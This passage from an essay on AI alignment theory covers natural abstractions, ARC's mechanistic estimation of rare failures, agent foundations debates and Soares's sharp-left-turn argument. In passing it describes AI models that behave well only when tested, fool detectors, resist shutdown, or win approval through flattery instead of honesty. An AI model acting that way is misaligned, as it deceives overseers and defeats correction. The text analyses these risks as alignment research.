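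Their objection about the choice of parts has been answered less fully. Suppose that two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. The position of either particle reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the displacement of one particle from the other. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so under this description the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that the physical world has a preferred division, because things mainly affect their immediate surroundings, and that it would be strange to use a variable that mixes five places far apart. One of the critics answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even for many particles. The 2025 paper does not resolve this dispute, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts.

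Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theory deals with information and leaves out how a mind encodes it. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them. Bob's concepts could likewise determine Alice's without there being any fast way to compute hers from his. The gear example has a milder version of the problem, since a mind that stores the sum and difference of the gear's speed and temperature has the same information as one that stores the two separately. The Othello network's record of the board seemed tangled for a similar reason, until Nanda and colleagues found the right variables. Wentworth fully accepted the objection and said that it had become his main subject, but the guarantee in the 2025 paper still covers only information.

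The most important objection for a compact theory is that the shared information may be large. Wentworth had assumed from his experience of physics that it would amount to a few numbers, as it does for a gas. The critics noted that no theorem established this, and he conceded that he had claimed too much. The Manhattan phone book is a counterexample. Either of two printed copies is enough to recover the full list of names and numbers, and given the list, the creases in one copy provide no information about the creases in the other. The list is therefore an almost perfect natural latent of the two copies, but it has no short description.

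A reader of the critique added that the theory ignores learning. Claiming that all minds learn the same abstractions requires working out which ones a mind can learn from limited data and computation. Chan, Lang and Jenner still thought the subject important and were glad somebody was working on it. Another reviewer praised Wentworth's intuitions but found his technical ideas oversold.

### The state of the evidence

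Wentworth's original plan was to build what he called a thermometer for abstractions. It would take a detailed simulation, calculate which information about each part matters far away, and write that information out in a standard form. Researchers could then train networks on the same simulation, look for the same variables inside them, and check whether people would recognise those variables. The plan ran into difficulty at the start because calculating the information directly would take far too much computation, and the search for a shortcut led to the theorems.

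In 2021 Wentworth expected to run experiments soon, and two years later the critics found it worrying that nobody had run a major one. He replied that he had made some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly rather than produce evidence to convince others. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time. Most of the recent work it lists is theoretical. The best-known experimental item is Huh and colleagues' paper on the platonic representation hypothesis, which did not calculate any natural latents.

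The evidence up to 2026 is therefore mostly indirect. Wentworth and Lorell cite the measured similarity between networks and small children's ability to learn a word from a handful of examples. A handful is too few to single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so children must already divide the world into likely candidates. That is good evidence that people share concepts before they share words. But children have nearly the same brains and senses, so we can infer little from this about how a very different mind would divide the world.

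*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as fairly low-dimensional summaries of the information relevant for prediction. Much of the disagreement is about whether relevance depends on who is predicting. Languages and academic fields divide their subjects differently, and some ancient cultures had no concept of the number zero. Wentworth thinks that people may divide snow into few kinds or many, but that others could still recognise each kind. Critics have also questioned his favourite example, the temperature of a gas, arguing that deriving heat from the motion of molecules already involves choices about how coarsely to describe them.

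The hypothesis seems much more plausible for some concepts than for others. A tree is a good candidate because it can be identified from its leaves, bark or DNA alone. A sense of justice probably depends on instincts that evolved in one social species, and a mind with a different history could predict the weather well without them. Numbers present a different problem, because no single object in a group shows how many there are. One reader asked where the number three is in a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor. Chan, Lang and Jenner observed that concepts such as agency look more like mathematical ideas than like trees, so a theory built for physical objects may not cover them.

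### Shared variables and tangled computation

If the hypothesis is true, researchers could know some of a network's variables without understanding how the network uses them. For example, if a network uses one batch of coin tosses to predict a second as well as possible, its internal activity must contain everything in the first batch that is relevant to the second. The two batches are therefore independent given that activity, and by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the activity determines any natural latent of the two batches. This holds whether the network applies a formula or ten thousand heuristics. The Othello network is a rough parallel, since it represents the board accurately but uses messy heuristics.

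This would be a compact but limited theory. Two one-line conditions would pick out the variables that capable predictors of the same system share, but they would not describe how a mind gets from those variables to a decision. For example, two weather forecasters may both follow air pressure while one solves equations and the other relies on rules of thumb. A theory of which quantities they follow would not predict either forecaster's mistakes.

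The list of variables could also be very long. Lillicrap and Kording's 30,000 kinds of object might all be natural abstractions, each with its own odd facts. A long list would be useful to Wentworth if each item was clear, because he hopes to use shared concepts to specify an AI's goals. It would be much less useful to someone who hoped to derive the contents of a mind from a few principles.

### Wentworth's efficiency argument

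Wentworth does not believe that the computation is only a tangle, at least in people. He gives the example of Benito, whose job over two years included building a prototype of an office, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth thinks people learn too efficiently for this range of abilities to come only from specialised heuristics that spread from person to person. He therefore considers some people's view that nobody has general intelligence wrong or at least incomplete.

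Suppose that 100 yes-or-no facts about a sled and its hill could affect the sled's speed. They allow about 10³⁰ combinations. If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had tried 100 combinations a day for 50 years, they would have covered less than a trillionth of them. People still learned that controlling a dozen or so factors is enough, so they must have used a better method than trying combinations at random. One such method is to halve the possibilities repeatedly. If a sled runs faster than it did yesterday, and just one of 1,000 changes is responsible, undoing half of the changes shows which half contains the cause. Repeating this finds the cause within ten runs, and the method works for any subject.

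Wentworth adds that researchers already know some general ways to generate heuristics. One is to drop a rule from a problem and solve the easier version. For example, a driver who ignores the rule that cars must stay on roads gets the straight-line distance to a town, which helps in choosing a turn on any map. The same method works in puzzles and scheduling. A mind that used it would contain many heuristics, as Minsky and Lenat expected, but also a short procedure that produced them.

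One reader objected that the efficiency might belong to culture instead of the individual. Researchers such as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have argued that much of human ability comes from tools and habits of thought that communities build up over generations and that each person mostly inherits. Wentworth replied that society may well be the right thing to study, but that the argument then applies to society, which also has to do something better than trying heuristics blindly and passing on the ones that work.

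The arithmetic of the sled supports him against blind search, since it already counts everyone who has ever lived. But the heuristics could also have accumulated in small steps. A cook who changes one ingredient at a time and keeps what tastes better will improve a stew without any theory of flavour, and apprentices can start from the improved recipe. Wolfram's grids reached their target in much the same way. When improvements are mostly independent, this process works without searching all the combinations. The argument also doesn't show how much of human efficiency comes from a general method and how much from starting with good variables. If people's genes or language already lead them to see the world in terms of a few quantities that matter, even a crude learner will find useful rules quickly.

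Slow accumulation explains least when a problem is new. No earlier generation had worked out how to get Benito's books abroad by Christmas, but he could telephone a courier, read a price list and ask a colleague, all aids that other people had invented.

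## What follows for alignment if no compact theory exists

Wentworth studies abstraction because he hopes shared concepts will help people build safe AI. His work belongs to theory-first alignment, the strategy of understanding intelligence or agency in general before trying to make powerful systems safe. The research programmes that follow this strategy rely on different assumptions, and one of them could succeed even if intelligence had no compact theory and every capable network were a tangle of heuristics.

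### What each programme needs to be true

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and decide, is the area of alignment research that depends most on a compact theory. In an online discussion of Ngo's 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah listed three claims that seemed to lie behind this work: researchers can learn more about ideal agents than they already know, this knowledge will help people build AI systems that they understand better than today's, and it will come soon enough to affect real systems. Shah accepted the first, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. A sceptic can therefore agree that there is a theory of ideal agents to find and still expect it to do little for alignment.

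Abram Demski, who then worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also pessimistic about the timing. He worked on the theory anyway because he was even more pessimistic about making powerful AI safe without it. Good results from other methods would therefore weaken the case for agent foundations, even if the theory went well.

Wentworth's plan to state an AI's goals in terms of shared concepts requires less than a compact theory of intelligence. People and networks must share the concepts people care about, and researchers must be able to locate them. The reasoning that connects the concepts can be arbitrarily messy. However, locating a concept is not enough. A network might have a clear concept of human wellbeing but use it only to predict what people will write. Researchers could then identify the concept and still not know how to make the network's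 decisions depend on it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a general way to explain why any given network behaves as it does. The explanations don't have to be short or understandable to people.

### Explanations for a computer to read

ARC's programme starts from the problem of rare catastrophic failures. Developers could build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, search for inputs that lead to catastrophic outputs, and train the model to stop producing them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) notes that a model cleverer than the detector could fool it, and that even with a perfect detector, developers would still have to estimate how often catastrophes happen. If they test the model on random inputs, they need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that it fails less than once in a million.

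Knowing a model's structure can make it possible to estimate the risk of rare failures with far fewer trials than random testing needs. Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to find one, while someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply them.

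ARC's Matching Sampling Principle is a conjecture that such knowledge never has to do worse than random testing. Suppose a network returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. An estimate of its average output from N random inputs has an expected squared error of 0.25/N, so with 10,000 inputs it will typically be off by about 0.005. The conjecture is that for every network design there is a program that gets at least as close in the same computing time, without treating the cases it has seen as a guide to those it hasn't. In symbols,

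E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

M is the network with weights θ, and x is a random input. G is the estimating program, π is an explanation of the network, and ε² is 1/N. E and Var are the average and the variance. A second random input, c, selects the question G must answer. Without c, the explanation could simply contain the answer. If c has 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and the principle allows an explanation only about as long as the list of weights.

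ARC calls the permitted kind of estimate "mechanistic", but has no formal definition of the word. Suppose a network reads 20 binary digits, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The program tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A tester relying on random samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic program would count only the 100 cases it had checked, out of about a million, and answer 0.0001. It may answer 1 only if it has an explanation of why the network always returns 1. This strictness matters because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tried.

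The principle is plausible because large departures from the expected result seldom happen by chance. ARC imagines a network with 100 binary inputs whose average output should be 0.5 but is 0.49. One possible reason is that only the first 10 inputs affect the output, and by luck 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation would state that the other 90 inputs don't matter, and the program would check the 1,024 combinations. If it had time for only 512, it would count the rest as half ones and half zeros, and would still do slightly better than random testing.

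ARC's programme needs a general estimating method, which might be short, and a long explanation for each network. This is the same division as in the view that the learning process is simple but what it learns is not. The programme doesn't need a compact theory of what networks contain, because its explanation of a real network could be as large as the network and just as unreadable.

Researchers also need a way to find the explanations. ARC proposes running a second program alongside the training that records each piece of structure as it forms and takes no longer than the training itself. One of ARC's researchers later wrote that recording during training may be necessary because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, nobody could explain them after the fact.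 The same researcher suggests that an explanation might be a series of programs that produce the weights, from a short one that takes very long to run to longer ones that run quickly. This would make use of the short training recipe, which is too slow by itself to answer questions about the network.

ARC has so far made the most progress on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that predicts the average output of wide, simple networks with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. It compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, and predicts that the step to trained networks will be much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of still-uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 weights. ARC's researcher admits that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the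 structure that training adds, and says that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". The plan also needs a precise statement of which outcomes are good, and ARC has done little work on this.

### What the limit says about real systems

Agent foundations faces a different difficulty, which is that its theorems may describe agents nobody will build. When Ngo restated his doubts in 2020, he distinguished how something functions from what its nature is. For example, engineers knew how voltage, current and resistance are related in a circuit before anyone knew that current was a flow of electrons, and the later discovery explained cases that the earlier one could not. Ngo had thought that agent foundations studied how intelligence functions, but now saw it as an attempt to find the nature of intelligence.

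Ngo still disagreed about the method. Much of this research asks what happens as intelligence increases without limit, just as Einstein imagined travelling at the speed of light. Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by analysing organisms with endless lives or infinitely many children, and thought the main insights came from observing actual plants and animals. So even if intelligence turned out to be intelligible in the sense of Salamon and colleagues, he expected people to learn what it is by studying real minds and networks, and expected the resulting theory to make little sense when applied to unlimited intelligence. The systems that worry people will be finite, and may differ from an ideal agent in the ways that matter for safety.

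Demski replied that agent foundations had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from standard decision theory and was trying to dismantle it. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. A reasoner with unlimited computing power doesn't need such probabilities because it can work out the answers. Ngo answered that if the ideal is incoherent, work that starts there and adds realistic limits won't get far. Demski pointed out that people already get good results from the ideal, as when a gambler multiplies each prize by its probability or a statistician weighs evidence. These successes show that the ideal is coherent enough for many purposes. But logical induction still needs enormous computing power, so it's weak evidence that starting from the ideal leads to systems anyone can build.

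Shah's objection was about precision. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer has to be so reliable that those who build on it can forget about it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python doesn't think about how the chip adds. If each layer behaves as expected 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, five layers will all do so only 59 per cent of the time. If each layer is 99.9 per cent reliable, all five will work 99.5 per cent of the time. Shah thought that an imprecise theory could support conclusions about things directly related to it, as natural selection supports the advice not to overuse antibiotics, but could rarely support anything two or more levels up. A theory of rationality would have to improve machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AI, and this seemed to him like too many steps.

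Daniel Filan offered counterexamples to Shah's objection. Business schools teach rough theories of management, and companies that apply them seem to do better. The founders of the United States built a government on a rough theory of liberty. Shah accepted these as cases of building one level above a theory. Filan also observed that a layer can tolerate failures in the layers beneath it, as a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail. This answers part of Shah's objection, but engineers can design for faulty transistors because they know roughly how often and in what way transistors fail. Nobody has such figures for how a trained network departs from an ideal agent.

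Demski expected a theory of agency to resemble the theory of evolution more than the theory of momentum, but he thought it could still be useful. Biologists, for example, used the concept of fitness to build the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also argued that confidence in a system's safety need not come from precise predictions. Computer security experts prefer an argument that relies on a few very likely assumptions to a detailed model of the attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that a theory of rationality is too far from a trained network to supply them.

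*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page, restates Shah's argument as a list of premises. It suggests that Demski would probably deny that theories of rationality must stay imprecise, while Yudkowsky and Soares would probably deny that an imprecise theory is of so little use. It also adds the premise that seems to me the hardest to reject, that even a precise theory may be difficult to apply to systems that people built without it.

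Shah conceded that a rough theory helps most when people have to get something right the first time. Without the theory of evolution, doctors would probably have noticed the danger of overusing antibiotics eventually, but after more deaths. The value of an imprecise theory therefore depends partly on whether people will be able to learn from failures of advanced AI. A theory can also be too imprecise to be useful. Filan expected a theory of limited reasoners about as neat as electromagnetism, and said he would otherwise turn towards experiments on deep learning. Demski thought something like evolutionary theory would be enough, but he agreed that it would make a big difference if theories of rationality could only be as vague as explanations of why the industrial revolution began in England.

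### Four cases

Whether general intelligence has a compact theory is a separate question from whether trained networks follow compact principles, either those of the general theory or some of their own. The answers can combine in four ways.

| Compact theory of intelligence | Trained networks | Agent foundations | Wentworth's plan | ARC's programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Follow it | Applies directly | Has good prospects | Has good prospects |
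| Exists | Do not follow it | Needs a new kind of AI, or networks that approach the ideal | Needs shared concepts | Needs long explanations |
| Does not exist | Follow principles of their own | Loses its main purpose | Needs shared concepts | Could use those principles |
| Does not exist | Follow none | Loses its main purpose | Needs shared concepts | Needs long explanations |

If a theory exists and networks follow it, researchers could derive facts about a future system before anyone trained it. But a theory good enough to make AI safe might also be good enough to build a dangerous one. Soares expects that whatever helps people aim an AI will also help them make it more capable, and that the gains in capability will come first.

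A theory of intelligence that networks didn't follow would be like the theory of addition, which identifies language models' wrong answers without predicting them. Agent foundations could still matter if engineers built AI from the theory instead of training it, much as cryptographers choose codes they can analyse. It could also matter if networks came closer to the theory's ideal as they improved, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

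Neural networks might have a compact theory even if general intelligence does not. Learning mechanics could then succeed, because it describes only one family of systems, those that learn by gradient descent. Its results might not carry over to other kinds of AI.

The prospects for theory are worst if neither level has compact principles. Wentworth's plan could still work if the shared concepts came from the world itself. ARC's could also work if every regular behaviour has an explanation no longer than the network and a program can find it. Agent foundations would offer only general warnings, such as that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

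### Three conclusions that need more premises

Even without a compact theory, developers might be able to gain knowledge about AI systems that goes beyond what tests show, and ARC's programme is an attempt to show that they can. Otherwise, alignment has to be empirical, with developers testing systems and fixing what goes wrong. Testing is enough only if dangerous behaviour appears in the tests. Soares compares the problem to choosing a dictator. The townspeople could make Bob the mock dictator of their town for a while to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that they can still throw him out, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army.

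A second inference is that superhuman AI can't be made safe, so nobody should build it. Medicine works without a compact theory because trials reveal which drugs are bad while limiting the harm. The inference therefore assumes that a serious failure of superhuman AI would leave no chance to try again, and that neither long explanations nor partial theories could prevent such a failure. The conclusion that nobody should build it also assumes that the benefits don't justify the risk.

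Soares recommends stopping although he thinks intelligence has a simple structure. *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) describes alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done before. Soares worries that people will build dangerous systems before they have the science, and that regulators won't be able to tell real solutions from false ones. He adds that a good theory can fail under new conditions, as Newton's mechanics does near the speed of light. The case for stopping therefore depends much more on time, and on how much harm a first mistake would do, than on whether a compact theory exists.

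Hanson drew a more reassuring conclusion from his view that competence consists of many separate abilities. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a leader's advantage stays small because firms buy and copy each other's small innovations and hire each other's staff. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights, or an AI that improved its own design, could quickly take one project far ahead.

Hanson's conclusion follows only if sudden superiority needs a single insight. Soares argues that human evolution is a counterexample, because natural selection had no insights and humans still surpassed every other animal in measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. Some of his critics reply that culture made the difference, and that AI systems will arrive in a world that already has it. Small improvements can also produce abrupt gains. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any of them does.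 An AI that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish 11 per cent of such projects, and one that does so 95 per cent of the time will finish 60 per cent.

Even if Hanson is right about the pace, a slow rise isn't necessarily safe. It gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, but in that time many companies could deploy flawed systems that together do the kind of harm people fear from one. Hanson's argument is therefore good evidence against a disaster caused by a single system, but weaker evidence that the total danger is low.

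### Whether values are harder to learn than skills

Soares's main argument about AI is that abilities will carry over to new situations more readily than good values will. He expects a system at some point to become competent far outside its training, a change he calls the "sharp left turn". In his view, different kinds of training all teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons have "a simple logical structure", much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out apples. Training therefore tends to push a system towards competence. But a competent system could have many different goals, and he thinks nothing pushes those goals towards human ones with similar force.

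Soares again argues from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and gave them hunger and sexual desire. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception and kept enjoying food instead of making reproduction their aim. Soares expects that an AI trained to accept being switched off will likewise stop accepting it once it understands that being switched off would defeat its other aims.

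In an online discussion of these ideas, one reader asked why learning values should differ from learning facts. The reader argued that reality and values are both complicated, but the process for learning either could be simple, and that people pick up the values around them as easily as facts, apparently with the same parts of the brain. Another participant agreed that values might have a fairly simple core. He guessed that human values grow from fewer than 1,000 innate elements, and probably fewer than 100, each about as complex as a crude face detector.

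He attributed the difference to the feedback instead. Almost any complicated, long-term reward encourages competence, because a more competent system earns more of it, but very few rewards specifically encourage good values. If people reward an AI for answers they approve of, it can learn either to give good answers or to win approval. Both produce the same answers as long as people can judge them, but different ones when the AI knows more than its judges. The first reader found this largely persuasive and noted that people who gain power often behave in a similar way.

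The argument that training can give AI systems the wrong goals doesn't need a compact theory of intelligence. If competence were a million separate skills, a demanding reward would still encourage all of them and still fail to distinguish honesty from flattery. A simple core adds a reason to expect sudden gains in ability, because a system that has learned one general method could become competent in many new areas at once. Someone who rejects the core therefore has less reason to expect sudden gains, but still has reason to worry about the system's goals.

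The analogy with evolution is also open to doubt. Developers can watch an AI's behaviour and change its training with foresight, which natural selection lacked. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, contrasts Soares's claim with the opposite claim that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. Its author is mostly pessimistic, but if the outcome depends on supervision, people have at least some control over it.

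### Theories of a part

Alignment might not need a theory of whole minds. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that it needs a theory of how data shape the structure inside a network and how that structure determines behaviour in new situations. Most current alignment methods change the training data, for instance by adding examples of good answers or people's judgements of which answer is better. Two networks can do equally well on those examples and behave differently elsewhere, and testing them on similar examples won't tell them apart.

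They take a first piece of such a theory from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It concerns an idealised learner that gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as it sees more data. Suppose it can end up near a simple solution u, which is slightly wrong, or a complicated solution v, which is what the designers intended. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is roughly

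(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) · n + (λ(v) − λ(u)) · log n

where ℓ is the average loss per example and λ measures the complexity of a solution. Suppose v has a loss that is lower by 0.001 and a complexity that is higher by 10. With 10,000 examples, the first term is −10 and the second is about +92, so the learner strongly favours the simple solution. With 200,000 examples the terms are −200 and about +122, and the learner favours the intended one. The change comes at about 117,000 examples.

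A developer could therefore write data that single out the right behaviour and still get a simpler substitute, such as a rule that follows instructions only in familiar cases. If human values are complicated, this makes Soares's worry more specific. But the formula describes an ideal learner, and gradient descent may not find the same solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers approached a simpler solution first and moved to a more complex one later, as the formula would suggest. Nobody can yet calculate λ for "honest" and "seems honest" in a large model, so the theory cannot yet be used to predict when this danger will arise.

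Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also dispute the view that experiments alone will be enough, citing steam engines. When the engines began to run at extreme pressures, people died in accidents, and engineers needed thermodynamics to make them safe. The comparison is a fair warning about systems in unfamiliar conditions, but it is less clear that theory was the main reason boilers became safer, since inspections and building standards also helped. The paper responds to those who think understanding is out of reach by noting that the inside of a star once seemed inaccessible too. It concedes that the degree of understanding that safety requires may still be unattainable.

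Another option is to develop a theory of a single safety property. An engineer can show that a bridge will hold a lorry without predicting where its paint will crack. In the same way, ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without fully explaining the model's thoughts. Simon and colleagues hope that a mechanics of learning will identify variables that regulators could use, since a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly. But some properties may not be separable from the rest of a mind. Whether an answer is deceptive, for example, depends on what the model knows, what it is trying to do and what its reader believes.

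### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers now disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Neel Nanda, who helped decode the network that adds on a clock face, leads a team at Google DeepMind that used to aim at reverse-engineering whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explains why the team now works on specific safety problems and measures its progress on tasks that stand in for them. He draws on Anthropic's work on Claude models that can tell when they are being tested, where a simple method of directly adjusting a model's internal activity changed this behaviour better than more complex methods did. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

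A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. This is a good reason for some people to keep working on ambitious questions, but it doesn't help anyone choose among them, because most ideas without a clear use never turn out to be useful.

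The turn to pragmatic work is only weak evidence against a compact theory. Researchers would make the same choice if a theory existed but they thought they were unlikely to find it before powerful AI arrived. Their failure to reverse-engineer whole models is also a failure to find explanations that a person can follow. ARC remains ambitious because it no longer requires this, so it could succeed even if Nanda is right about human understanding.
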